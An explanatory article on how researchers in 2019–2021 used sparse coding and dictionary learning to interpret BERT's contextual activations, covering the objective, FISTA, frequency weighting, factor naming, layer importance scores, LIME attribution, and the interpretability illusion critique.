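# Sparse coding of BERT's contextual activations, 2019–2021

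## What are contextual activations, and why describe them with sparse codes?

BERT is a neural network that turns a passage of text into lists of numbers, one for each word or fragment of a word. Google researchers released it in 2018, and for some years it was a standard starting point for software that classifies text or answers questions about it. The lists are useful to other programs, but people cannot read them. Between 2019 and 2021, a few researchers tried to make them readable with sparse coding, which rewrites each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns. In November 2020, Gábor Berend used the technique to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues used it in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* to show what BERT's successive stages represent.

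### From text to hidden states

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT mainly on a fill-in-the-blank task. They took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of those, and adjusted the network's weights to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. A second task was to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Nobody annotated this text for grammar or meaning, so any information about either in BERT's activations is a by-product of the two prediction tasks.

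BERT operates on tokens. A token may be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a word piece, which is a fragment of a word. The vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and a rare word is split into several pieces, each with its own list of numbers. The splits can be awkward. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, reports that two numbers in a text can be split into quite different pieces even when their values are similar.

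BERT first represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version and 1,024 in the large one. This vector is the sum of three others: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. A stack of layers then changes the vector, 12 layers in the base version and 24 in the large. Within each layer, self-attention computes weighted mixtures of information from all the tokens in the passage, and a fully connected network processes the result. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called the token's hidden state, contextual embedding, or contextual activation at that layer.

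Each layer computes an update, and a skip connection adds it to the incoming vector. Normalisation then rescales the sum to give the new hidden state. Apart from that rescaling, the hidden state at layer 6 is the input vector plus six updates. Yun and colleagues built their method on this structure, hypothesising that the hidden state at any layer is a superposition of representations from all the layers below. If so, one list of directions can describe the hidden states at every layer. The skip connections make this plausible but do not guarantee it, because a later update can cancel an earlier one.

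BERT's input vector for the word "left" is the same in every sentence, except for the parts that encode position and segment. Two of the passages that Yun and colleagues print contain the phrases "the mob eventually left" and "by the left hand". In the first, self-attention can mix in information from "mob" and "eventually"; in the second, it can mix in information from "hand" and from the "right thigh" a few words earlier. These different updates produce different hidden states for "left". Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single static vector, so both senses of "left" share one vector. Linguists call a word with several related senses polysemous, and much of the work on sparse codes began with such words.

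*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared BERT's hidden states for the same word across different sentences. They were less similar in the upper layers than in the lower ones. At any layer, the best single fixed vector would account, on average, for less than 5% of the variation in a word's hidden states, after adjusting for the fact that BERT's vectors all lie in a narrow cone and so are similar to begin with. Polysemy cannot be the whole cause of this variation, because function words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the most variable and have few senses.

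Other studies, which Rogers and colleagues summarise, did find that the hidden states of an ambiguous word cluster by sense. The two results are consistent if sense is one of several influences on a hidden state. One study in the survey found that a word's hidden state also depends on the position of its sentence in the input. Labelling each hidden state with a single sense would leave out most of these influences.

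### Single coordinates and probing classifiers

Yun and colleagues looked for meaning in single coordinates of the 768 by checking what the tokens with the largest values had in common. They found no readable meaning, and the size of single coordinates followed no clear pattern from layer to layer. They do not give a cause, but a likely one is that the next layer multiplies the hidden state by matrices that mix all the coordinates, so training does little to align a pattern with any one of them. A pattern can just as well lie along a direction that combines many coordinates with fixed weights.

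Most researchers instead used probing classifiers. To probe a model, they freeze it, collect its hidden states for tokens with a known property, such as part of speech, and train a small classifier to predict the property from the hidden state alone. If the classifier succeeds on tokens outside its training set, the hidden states carry information about the property. Researchers found this way that BERT's hidden states carry information about parts of speech, syntactic roles and types of named entity, among other things. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's logic and defects.

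However, a high score can reflect the classifier more than BERT. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes a control task with randomised labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They subtracted the control score from the real one. The gap tended to be wide for linear probes, but more complex probes could score high on the real task and nearly as high on the control task. Even when a probe passes this check, its success is a correlation and doesn't show whether BERT uses the information when it predicts a missing word.

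Yun and colleagues list three limits of their own:

1. Most probing tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, are too simple for a good score to reflect the model's true capacity.
2. A probe can only verify a structure that researchers already had in mind. It cannot reveal one that they had not thought of.
3. It is hard to locate where in the network the model learns the relevant representation.

They credit the list to Rogers and colleagues, whose section on limitations instead stresses that a probe's failure does not prove the information is missing, and that different probing methods can lead to contradictory conclusions. The third limit is also open to dispute, because researchers had trained probes on successive layers. The problem was that their results conflicted, for instance over whether part-of-speech information is easiest to recover from early or middle layers.

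Sparse coding addresses the second limit most directly. The algorithm receives hidden states without labels, and people look for meanings only afterwards. It still doesn't separate correlation from use, because a direction that recurs in thousands of hidden states may not affect BERT's predictions.

### Dictionaries and sparse codes

A dictionary, in this sense, is a learned set of directions that rebuild the original vectors when added together in the right amounts. The sparse code of a vector is the list of those amounts, one coefficient per direction, nearly all of them zero. In symbols:

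x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

Here x is the vector, the φs are directions shared by all vectors, and the αs are coefficients specific to each vector. The algorithm has to find the directions and the coefficients, balancing accurate reconstruction against keeping the number of active directions small.

Yun and colleagues illustrate the idea by writing a static vector for "apple" as a weighted sum of directions. The coefficients are 0.22 for "mobile&IT", 0.16 for "fruit", 0.11 for "organism" and 0.09 for "dessert", and a term called "other" makes up the remaining 0.42.

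People added the names. The example matches one in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), where someone chose the label "mobile&IT" for a direction whose words with the largest coefficients include "ipad", "iphone" and "itunes". "Other" combines the smaller contributions, so it isn't a single direction, and it is the largest term in the sum. The numbers add up to exactly 1, which sparse coding doesn't require, so they are probably shares of a total. In that paper, the directions have length one and the word vectors have an average length of about 7.2, so a typical word's raw coefficients must add up to roughly seven or more.

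Their dictionary had 1,000 directions for vectors of 300 numbers. A dictionary with more directions than the vectors have dimensions is overcomplete. It can hold far more patterns than there are coordinates, but each vector can then be written exactly in infinitely many ways, and sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them. For example, if a dictionary contains east, north and north-east, an arrow on a map that runs one kilometre east and one kilometre north can be written as 1 east plus 1 north, or as about 1.41 north-east. The second code is sparser because it uses one direction instead of two.

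Both Zhang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues use non-negative sparse coding, in which every coefficient is zero or positive, so a direction is either absent from a vector or present to some degree. This rules out representing "apple" as a lot of "fruit" minus a little "vehicle", which would be hard to interpret. The constraint may make little difference in practice, since Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, allowed negative coefficients when they coded static word vectors, and almost all the coefficients were positive anyway.

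Clustering, the more familiar way to sort unlabelled vectors, gives each vector one label. Arora and colleagues point out that it is a limiting case of sparse coding. If each vector can use only one direction, the directions become the centres of ordinary clusters. Allowing several directions per vector makes the clusters overlap. For the hidden state of "left" in "the mob eventually left", clustering might return only the label "departed", whereas a sparse code could have one coefficient for the departing sense, another for the past tense and a third for some feature of the surrounding phrase.

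A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a dictionary and computes a vector's sparse code in a single forward pass, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every vector. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders widely on language models since 2023.

### From static word vectors to BERT

Sparse coding came to language from the study of vision. Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to natural images in 1996, and Olshausen later co-wrote both the "apple" work on static vectors and the paper on BERT. By 2015, other researchers had already computed sparse codes of word vectors to make the vectors more useful in language tasks. Arora and colleagues instead wanted to find the senses of ambiguous words.

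They first created an artificial ambiguous word by taking two unrelated words, treating every occurrence of either as the same new word, and training a vector for it. The new vector lay very close to the plane spanned by the two original vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vector and the plane averaged 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The new vector was roughly a weighted sum of the original two. The more common word had a weight near 1, and the rarer word's weight fell only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. At a ratio of ten to one, their formula still gives the rarer word a weight of about one half. If real ambiguous words behave in the same way, a word's static vector is a sum of vectors for its senses, and even an uncommon sense contributes enough to be detected.

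To find such traces, Arora and colleagues represented each of about 60,000 word vectors as a combination of at most five directions, chosen from a dictionary of about 2,000. The five for "tie" include one near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "goalless" and "equaliser", and one near "wires" and "cables". Another, near "operatic" and "soprano", is a mistake. Arora and colleagues report that such mistakes are common in the last one or two directions for a word. When they repeated the procedure from different random starting points, a large fraction of the directions reappeared. They filtered out around 100 directions that looked meaningless.

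Zhang and colleagues used the method to study static word vectors and called the directions "word factors". They couldn't interpret somewhat under 10% of the factors. They tested the rest by adding them to word vectors. Adding the "female" factor to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding the "superlative" factor to "good" led to "best". These are selected examples, but there is better evidence that the factors track real relations between words. On a standard set of word analogies, a rule that used groups of related factors raised accuracy for GloVe vectors from 72.7% to 78.0%. The factors also reflected the training text. "King" had a "bedding" factor in vectors trained on a web crawl, where king-size beds are a common topic, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia.

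A static vector for "tie" can at best show that the word has a clothing sense and a football sense, not which one a particular sentence uses. Arora and colleagues left the choice between senses in context to future work. Zhang and colleagues named contextual vectors as a next step and reported preliminary results on transformer models, the family that includes BERT. In November 2019, *Sparse associative memory based on contextual code learning for disambiguating word senses* combined sparse binary codes with a language model's contextual vectors to choose word senses, and listed BERT among the models still to try.

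Berend applied sparse coding to BERT a year later, with a method that scores each listed sense of a word against the sparse code of the word's hidden state. Yun and colleagues followed in March 2021. Two of them, Yubei Chen and Olshausen, had worked on the word factors. The new paper kept the same non-negative coding but learned a single dictionary from the hidden states of all 12 layers of BERT's base version. Each direction in that dictionary is called a "transformer factor". Yun and colleagues do not cite Berend, whose method needed a list of senses to choose from, and they wanted to see which patterns would appear without one.

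## How is a sparse dictionary learned from BERT's hidden states?

Yun and colleagues treated the search for directions and coefficients as a minimisation problem, as did Berend (2020) in *Sparsity Makes Sense*. Their formulas are almost the same, but their data and settings differ, and some of these differences limit how far their results can be compared.

### The model and its objective

Yun and colleagues assume that every hidden state x has the form

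x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0

Here x is a column of 768 numbers. Φ (phi) is the dictionary, a table with 768 rows and m columns, in which each column is one direction. The sparse code α lists the m coefficients, none of them negative, so Φα is shorthand for the weighted sum of directions. Whatever the sum misses goes into ε, which the model treats as Gaussian noise that is small relative to x. (Berend calls the dictionary D and uses the letter Φ for a different table, which links directions to word senses.)

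Given a dictionary, the code for x is the α that minimises

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The difference x − Φα is the residual, the part of x that the code does not rebuild, and ‖x − Φα‖² is its squared length. The ½ cancels the factor of 2 that appears when the squared term is differentiated. ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is just their sum when none are negative. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty per unit of coefficient, so raising it gives sparser codes that rebuild x less accurately.

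Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients would be a more direct way to encourage sparsity, but the search would be infeasible because there are more than 10⁶² ways to pick 30 directions out of 1,500. The sum of the coefficients and the squared error are both convex, so a search that minimizes their total can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also the global minimum. Penalizing the sum also makes some coefficients exactly zero. A penalty on squared coefficients is almost zero for very small coefficients, so it would leave hundreds of them in place. The penalty λ‖α‖₁ increases by λ per unit of coefficient, even starting from zero, so a direction's coefficient stays at zero unless increasing it reduces the error faster than that.

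Earlier work on static vectors had limited each word to five directions. Zhang and colleagues rejected a fixed limit because different words may need different numbers of directions. A penalty lets the number vary from vector to vector.

The objective can also be interpreted probabilistically. Suppose the noise in each coordinate has variance σ² and each coefficient follows an exponential distribution with mean s, so that small coefficients are more common than large ones. The α that minimises the objective is then the most probable code for x, with λ = σ²/s. Under this interpretation, a large λ suits noisy vectors or vectors whose coefficients are typically small.

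### Finding the codes

Because the dictionary Φ and the codes α are multiplied together, finding both at once isn't a convex problem, but it becomes convex when either one is fixed. Yun and colleagues therefore alternate between inferring the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed.

To illustrate the first step, suppose the dictionary has three directions in two dimensions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The vector x = (1.2, 1.6) can be written exactly as 1.2 of A plus 1.6 of B, or as 2 of C. Neither code has any error, so they differ only in the penalty. At λ = 0.27, the value that Yun and colleagues settled on, the penalty is 0.27 × 2.8 = 0.756 for A and B, and 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 for C alone. Of these two codes, the first step therefore favors C alone.

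The minimum cost is slightly lower than either of these, and the code that reaches it uses 1.73 of C and nothing else. This code rebuilds x as (1.038, 1.384) and leaves a residual of (0.162, 0.216), which has length 0.27. Its cost is ½ × 0.27² + 0.27 × 1.73, or about 0.504.

To confirm that no other code does better, take the inner product of each direction with the residual, that is, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add. The result is the rate at which the error term falls as that direction's coefficient grows. At a minimum, the rate must equal λ for every direction in use and must not exceed λ for any direction at zero. The rates here are:

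- A: 0.162, below 0.27, so its coefficient stays at zero.
- B: 0.216, also below 0.27, so its coefficient stays at zero.
- C: 0.6 × 0.162 + 0.8 × 0.216 = 0.27, exactly λ.

For a convex problem these conditions are sufficient, so 1.73 of C is the optimum.

The penalty has selected C over the combination of A and B, and it has shrunk C's coefficient from 2 to 1.73. It lowers a coefficient by the same amount whether the pattern is weak or strong, at least when a code has a single active direction of length 1. A coefficient of 0.5 would therefore fall to 0.23, and one of 0.2 would fall to zero. Wang (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, reports that shrinkage still often affects sparse autoencoders that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

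Even if some process had produced x by adding 1.2 of A to 1.6 of B, the optimum would still be 1.73 of C, because the objective contains no information about how x arose. A sparse code is the description of a vector that minimizes the objective for a given dictionary, so showing that BERT built the vector from the elements in that code requires separate evidence.

In two dimensions one can find the optimum by hand. For real hidden states, Yun and colleagues used FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009. It starts from some code, usually all zeros, and repeats the update

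α ← max(0, α + ηΦᵀ(x − Φα) − ηλ)

The term Φᵀ(x − Φα) lists the inner product of each direction with the current residual. Each update adds η times this inner product to the direction's coefficient, subtracts ηλ, and replaces any negative result with zero. If the step size η is too large, the updates overshoot.

A step size of 0.5 is safe for the example. Starting from zero, the first update gives coefficients of 0.465 for A, 0.665 for B and 0.865 for C, so all three directions are active. The second update changes them to 0.438, 0.652 and 0.892. A and B shrink because C covers most of what they cover with a smaller sparsity penalty. Further updates bring A and B to zero and C to 1.73.

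The "fast" in FISTA's name refers to momentum. From the third update on, FISTA starts each update from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of its last move. With momentum, the upper bound on the remaining error after k updates shrinks in proportion to 1/k² rather than 1/k. Yun and colleagues found that 300 updates were usually enough, but ran 1,000 to guard against numerical problems.

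### Updating the directions

Once the codes are fixed, the sparsity penalty is constant, so the dictionary update only has to reduce the reconstruction error. Each direction moves towards the residuals of the hidden states that use it, with each residual weighted by that state's coefficient for the direction.

Suppose the next vector is (1.25, 1.55). Its code in the same dictionary is 1.72 of C, and its residual is (0.218, 0.174), which points further to the right than C does. If this were the only vector, the best new C would be about (0.63, 0.78), which points in the same direction as the vector. With many vectors, C would be a compromise among all those whose codes include it. Repeated over millions of hidden states, these small turns bring the directions into line with recurring patterns.

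No direction in the dictionary may be longer than 1. Without this limit, doubling the length of every direction and halving every coefficient would leave the reconstructions unchanged but halve the penalty. Repeating this would drive the penalty towards zero without making the coefficients any sparser.

The limit also prevents training from undoing the shrinkage. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the residual points exactly along C, so only making C longer would help, but C already has length 1.

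Yun and colleagues drew 200 hidden states at a time, inferred their codes with FISTA, and updated the dictionary by a single step before drawing the next 200. The step accounts for curvature, meaning how quickly the error responds to a change in each direction. A full calculation would include how changes in different directions interact, which requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per direction. They kept only the matrix's diagonal, which reduces the inversion to division. They repeated the cycle 200,000 times, for a total of 40 million draws, which took about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

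This procedure lowers the error but may not find the best possible dictionary, and different starting points can produce different dictionaries. Arora and colleagues' restarts on static vectors suggest that the risk is moderate, although they used a different form of sparse coding.

### Why frequent words get less weight

In a random sample of running text, "the" and "a" appear far more often than almost any other word, so without a correction they would influence the directions most. Zhang and colleagues had sampled static word vectors in proportion to word frequency. A few factors they couldn't interpret seemed to group either very common or very rare words regardless of meaning, and they suspected the sampling was partly responsible.

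Yun and colleagues added a correction so that every word in the vocabulary would contribute equally. Their diagonal matrix Ω (omega) holds a weight of 1/√f for each hidden state, where f is the frequency of its token. They print the dictionary step as minimising ½‖X − ΦΩA‖², where X holds the minibatch's hidden states as columns and A holds their codes.

This can't be what they computed, because the dimensions don't match. With 200 hidden states in the minibatch, Ω has 200 rows and 200 columns. A matrix that stands between Φ and A must instead have one row and one column per direction. The likely intention is

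½‖(X − ΦA)Ω‖²

Here Ω multiplies the residual of each hidden state by that state's weight. Squaring turns 1/√f into 1/f, which is the correction the stated aim requires. If one word is 10,000 times as common as another, it appears in the minibatches 10,000 times as often, but each of its squared errors gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. Putting Ω at the end of the original expression, as in X − ΦAΩ, would also make the dimensions match, but it would scale down the reconstruction and not the target, so even a perfect code would produce an error.

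The blogger credwood, who adapted the released code to other models, describes the training in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* as weighting each token's error by the inverse of the token's frequency. This informal description supports the corrected formula, whose gradient multiplies the residual by 1/f.

The weights affect only the dictionary update, and FISTA infers the code of "the" in the same way as the code of any other token. Because each word gets equal weight, all the occurrences of "the" together count no more than a rare word's few occurrences, even though the hidden states of "the" vary more from sentence to sentence than those of most words. This weighting probably leaves more of the dictionary for particular words and less for the many contexts of common ones. Berend's objective has no such weights, so every token in the training text counts the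 same.

### The two set-ups side by side

Berend took BERT's hidden states for SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people have labelled 226,036 of the 802,443 tokens with word senses. Berend learned the dictionary from all the tokens and used the labels only later. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, Berend averaged the hidden states of the pieces to get one vector per word at each layer. Yun and colleagues coded the pieces separately.

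| | Yun and colleagues | Berend |
|---|---|---|
| BERT version | base, uncased | large, cased |
| Dimensions of a hidden state | 768 | 1,024 |
| Training text | not named; probably WikiText | SemCor, 802,443 tokens |
| Length of the vectors | apparently not rescaled | rescaled to 1 |
| Dictionaries | one for all layers | one per layer |
| Number of directions | not given | 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000 |
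| λ | 0.27, after trying values from 0.03 to 3 | 0.05 throughout |
| Weights for word frequency | yes | no |
| Software or algorithm | FISTA, with minibatches of 200 | SPAMS, a library for sparse coding |
| Computing time | about two days for 200,000 steps on one graphics card | about 40 minutes per layer for 3,000 directions on an Intel Xeon processor |
| Average nonzero coefficients per token | not given | roughly 15 to 50 |

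In Berend's codes, the average number of nonzero coefficients depends on the layer and the dictionary size. Even 50 active directions out of 1,500 would be only 3.3%, and 15 out of 3,000 would be 0.5%. Reading a complete code would still require making sense of dozens of directions for a single token.

Yun and colleagues do not state the size of their dictionary or the text they used. They say that the number of directions typically exceeds the number of dimensions, which would mean more than 768. The publicly displayed factors are numbered 0 to 531, so if the dictionary is that large, they are only a selection.

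The training text was probably WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the passages that Yun and colleagues print, hyphens appear between at-signs and a placeholder replaces rare words, both of which are typical of WikiText. The samples that credwood shows from the same pipeline contain section headings between rows of equals signs, which are also typical of WikiText. These samples also show that the code cut the text by length and ignored sentence boundaries. The three printed samples have roughly 50 words each. If they are typical, BERT computed each hidden state from no more than a short paragraph of context.

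The effect of λ depends on the length of the vectors, so the table doesn't establish that Yun and colleagues had sparser codes than Berend, even though their λ was more than five times as large. Multiplying both x and λ by ten multiplies every optimal coefficient by ten and leaves the same directions active. A λ of 0.27 for vectors of length 10 is therefore as strict as 0.027 for vectors of length 1.

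Berend rescaled every hidden state to length 1. Yun and colleagues mention no rescaling, and one of their results shows that they didn't rescale to length 1. For a vector of length 1, a code of all zeros has an objective value of ½, so the best code's value is at most ½. At λ = 0.27, the best code's coefficients can add up to at most 0.5/0.27, or about 1.85. But Yun and colleagues report a coefficient of 9.5 for a single factor on a single token. By the same argument, that token's hidden state had a length of at least 2.26.

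Berend's printed formula also omits the ½ in front of the squared error, so a λ of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.025 in the version used here. Taking both formulas as printed, Yun and colleagues' penalty was stricter only for hidden states with a vector length below about 11. Equally strict penalties still wouldn't produce equally sparse codes, because the number of active directions also depends on the dictionary and the BERT model.

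Yun and colleagues tried values across a hundredfold range but don't explain why they chose 0.27. In the example with A, B and C, the lowest value in their range gives 1.97 of C, and the highest gives an empty code, because even C has an inner product of only 2 with x. A natural check would be to compare the number of active directions with how accurately the codes reconstruct the hidden states, but neither work reports that accuracy.

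### One dictionary for all layers

Berend tested BERT's layers one at a time, so a separate dictionary for each was enough. Separate dictionaries are hard to compare, though, because the fortieth direction learned at layer 6 has no particular connection with the fortieth at layer 7. Following a pattern from one layer to the next would first require working out which directions correspond.

Yun and colleagues wanted to follow patterns across layers, so they pooled hidden states from different layers and learned a single dictionary of directions for all of them. They reasoned that, because of BERT's skip connections, a pattern added by one layer should still be present along the same direction several layers later. The shared dictionary lets them directly compare a factor's coefficients at layer 2 and layer 10. In support, they report that each factor's strength changes fairly smoothly from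 layer to layer.

The pool of hidden states may have been smaller than the formula suggests. According to credwood, the code collected them from every other layer, and the examples from Yun and colleagues show only even-numbered layers, from 0 to 10. If so, the directions had to fit the odd-numbered layers without any training on them.

The normalisation after each addition also weakens the argument from skip connections. BERT's normalisation multiplies every coordinate by its own learned scale, which can change a vector's direction as well as its length. A small change in direction would do little harm, since the old direction would still fit fairly well. But if the changes add up over many layers, or if a later layer rewrites a pattern in a different form, the dictionary needs a second direction for that pattern. The same pattern will then appear as two factors, one weakening over the layers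 as the other strengthens.

Pooling also gives layers with longer hidden-state vectors more influence on the learned directions, because at the same relative accuracy, a vector twice as long leaves four times the squared error. Whether this biases the findings about what each layer represents depends on how the coefficients are used to reach them.

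## How is a factor given a meaning and a layer?

A trained dictionary is a set of numbered, unnamed directions. Yun and colleagues name a factor by reading the passages in which its coefficient is largest. They average those large coefficients at each layer to place the factor in the network. For patterns that span many words, they also measure which tokens the coefficient depends on.

### Naming a factor from its top examples

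For each factor and layer, they rank the tokens by the factor's coefficient, which they call its activation, and keep the 1,000 highest. Someone then reads these tokens in context and writes down what they share. The method comes from research on image networks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it MaxAct and gives the usual justification that a sparse direction should activate for only one pattern, so its strongest examples should reveal that pattern.

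The weakness of this method is that the top 1,000 tokens show only a factor's strongest activations. Yun and colleagues do not say how many tokens they searched. If they searched a million and a factor was active on 20,000, the 19,000 that nobody read could show a different pattern.

The examples are also not all independent. Yun and colleagues print 15 for a factor labelled "doing something again", but some of the snippets overlap, so the 15 come from only ten passages.

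A factor's printed examples can also support more than one label. In all 15 examples for a factor labelled "past tense", a magazine, critic, record company or similar body ranks, describes or releases something. "Reviews and releases" would fit them just as well, but only "past tense" implies that the factor would also be active on past-tense verbs in an account of a battle.

Hand-written labels can also hide differences between directions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined 722 sparse autoencoder features that experts had labelled by hand, and found only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Some repetition is natural, since the features came from two models and 18 layers, and the same pattern can recur in several places. But in their notes, the experts distinguished plural nouns in algebra from those in scientific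 text, a difference the label omits.

### Finding a factor's layer

The importance score of factor c at layer l is the mean of its 1,000 largest activations there:

I(c, l) = (1/1000) × (sum of the 1,000 largest values of α꜀ at layer l)

The scores form a curve when plotted against layer number. Yun and colleagues read an early peak followed by a slow decline as a sign of low-level information, usually one meaning of one word. Most factors whose curves peak after layer 6 capture longer patterns. The curves for phrase-level and long-range patterns both rise late, so Yun and colleagues tell them apart by reading examples. credwood lists automating this step as future work.

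As a control, Yun and colleagues use single coordinates, whose curves have no clear shape. Skip connections carry coordinates forward just as they carry factors, so this is useful evidence that skip connections alone don't produce the factors' clean curves. But the training method may also shape the curves. It fits each factor to groups of similar hidden states, and if a group stands out most at one layer, the factor's curve will tend to peak there. A dictionary learned in the same way from an untrained BERT would be a closer comparison and give a better idea of how much of the shape comes from the method.

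The peak marks the layer where a factor's strongest activations are largest, but the factor may first appear in an earlier layer. A curve that peaks at layer 8 may have been climbing since layer 4. The top 1,000 tokens can also differ from layer to layer, so the curve doesn't follow one group of tokens through the network.

The score also does not depend on how often a factor is active, as long as it is active on at least 1,000 tokens. Suppose a factor has an activation of 6 on 1,000 tokens at layer 4, and an activation of 5 on 200,000 tokens at layer 8. Its scores are 6 and 5, so the curve peaks at layer 4, although the factor contributes far more to rebuilding hidden states at layer 8. If a factor is active on fewer than 1,000 tokens, the average includes zeros, so a factor with an activation of 9 on only 100 tokens scores 0.9.

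Finally, the score uses raw coefficients, which depend on the length of the hidden state, and that length may differ between layers. Doubling the vector (1.2, 1.6) from the earlier example raises its coefficient for C from 1.73 to 3.73, though its direction is unchanged. If hidden states are longer at some layers, that alone will raise the scores there. This can't explain why some factors peak early and others late, since it would shift all the curves the same way, but it could move individual peaks by a layer or more. Dividing each activation by the length of its hidden state would be a simple check.

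### Tracing an activation to particular tokens

A top example shows the token on which a factor is active, but what causes the activation may be anywhere in the passage. To find the cause, Yun and colleagues use LIME, a 2016 method for explaining the output of any model. They take a passage where the factor is highly active, replace random tokens with BERT's token for unknown words, run the altered passage through BERT, and compute the factor's activation again at the same position. After many runs, they fit a linear model that predicts the activation based on which tokens were left in place.

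In the standard form of weighted ridge regression, the fit chooses the weights w that minimise

Σₙ dₙ (yₙ − zₙ·w)² + σ‖w‖²

Here n counts the altered passages, yₙ is the activation in passage n, and zₙ is a list with a 1 for each token kept and a 0 for each token masked. The model's prediction, zₙ·w, is the sum of the weights of the tokens kept. The last term, the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small and stable when few runs separate the effects of two tokens. (In the formula that Yun and colleagues print, the matrix of dₙ values stands where its dimensions don't fit, much like the frequency weights in their dictionary step.)

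The weight dₙ gives more influence to passages closer to the original. Yun and colleagues set it to the cosine similarity between zₙ and a vector of ones, which equals the square root of the share of tokens kept. A passage with half its tokens masked therefore has a weight of 0.71, and one with 90% masked has 0.32.

Yun and colleagues run the procedure twice. After the first fit, they select the k tokens with the largest weights, positive or negative, and repeat the masking on those tokens only. This limits the second round to the tokens most likely to matter, but it cannot recover a token that the first fit missed. They then colour the passage by the final weights, using red for tokens that raise the activation and green for tokens that lower it. They say that negative weights are hard to interpret.

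A sum of weights poorly describes a pattern whose parts matter only in combination. Suppose a factor has an activation of 6 when a phrase appears twice and 0 when either copy is masked. If we treat each copy as one token and leave out the ridge penalty, the best fit gives each copy a weight of about 2.2. The linear model predicts 4.4 for both copies and 2.2 for one, but the true values are 6 and 0. On the coloured passage, the two copies look much as they would if each had raised the activation independently. This is a particular problem for long-range patterns, which Yun and colleagues use LIME to interpret.

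The masked text also differs from BERT's normal input. In BERT's fill-in-the-blank training, most gaps held a special mask token rather than the unknown-word token. A drop in activation can therefore come from the unusual input as well as from the missing word.

One of Yun and colleagues' own tests suggests how large this effect can be. A factor for strings of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on a sentence from an album review. The activation fell to 7.8 when they deleted three of the adjectives, and to 5.3 when they replaced the same three with the unknown-word token. The comparison is inexact because deletion also moves the remaining words closer together, but the replacement tokens may have caused more than half of the drop from 9.5 to 5.3.

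In a later version of their paper, Yun and colleagues mention alternative tools that use the transformer's own structure and might give better visualizations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* describes another alternative, which shortens a passage while keeping at least half of the original activation. This leaves a short text instead of one full of unknown words. Using the shortened passages instead of whole ones identifies more of the relevant examples, but with lower precision.

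### The interpretability illusion

In April 2021, a month after Yun and colleagues' paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) challenged the practice of reading meanings from top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues fed BERT sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, questions paired with sentences that might answer them, Wikipedia, and books. For each sentence, they took the final-layer hidden state of the special token that BERT places at the start of every input, which often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. For each collection, they then selected the sentences with the largest values on a given coordinate and asked annotators, who didn't know how the sentences had been chosen, to describe any pattern they saw.

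Annotators confidently described one coordinate in three mutually incompatible ways, each based on a different collection. Across all four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate, compared with the one pattern expected if a coordinate had a consistent meaning. Someone who had read only the Wikipedia examples would have had no reason to doubt the description based on them.

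Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with directions chosen at random. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the comparison:

| What the annotators saw | Number tested | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a coordinate | 25 coordinates | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 directions | 82% |
| Sentences chosen at random | 29 sets | 14% |

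The original paper reports no confidence intervals, according to the survey. The gap between top sentences and random sentences is far too wide to be due to chance, even though 14% of 29 sets is only four sets. The two-point gap between coordinates and random directions could easily be due to chance at these sample sizes. A nameable pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore no evidence that the direction has a special role in BERT.

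Part of the cause is the geometry of the hidden states. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also contains only a narrow slice of possible sentences. The sentences farthest along a direction might be sports results in Wikipedia and angry dialogue in the books, which share only a large value along that direction. Annotators can also see patterns that aren't there, as they did in the four random sets.

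Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global directions, which track a concept in all text, from those that track it only within one collection and those where the concept appears only in a local group of examples. They found tentative evidence that some global directions exist. The top examples from a single collection don't show which kind a direction is.

### How far does this apply to transformer factors?

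Yun and colleagues apparently took their examples from one body of text, probably Wikipedia articles, and named most factors from the examples where each factor was strongest. They did not test random directions, and in most cases they did not test a second body of text. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge a risk of "cherry-picking" and point readers to a website where they can look up other factors. This helps with the concern about which factors were selected, but the website shows the same kind of top examples.

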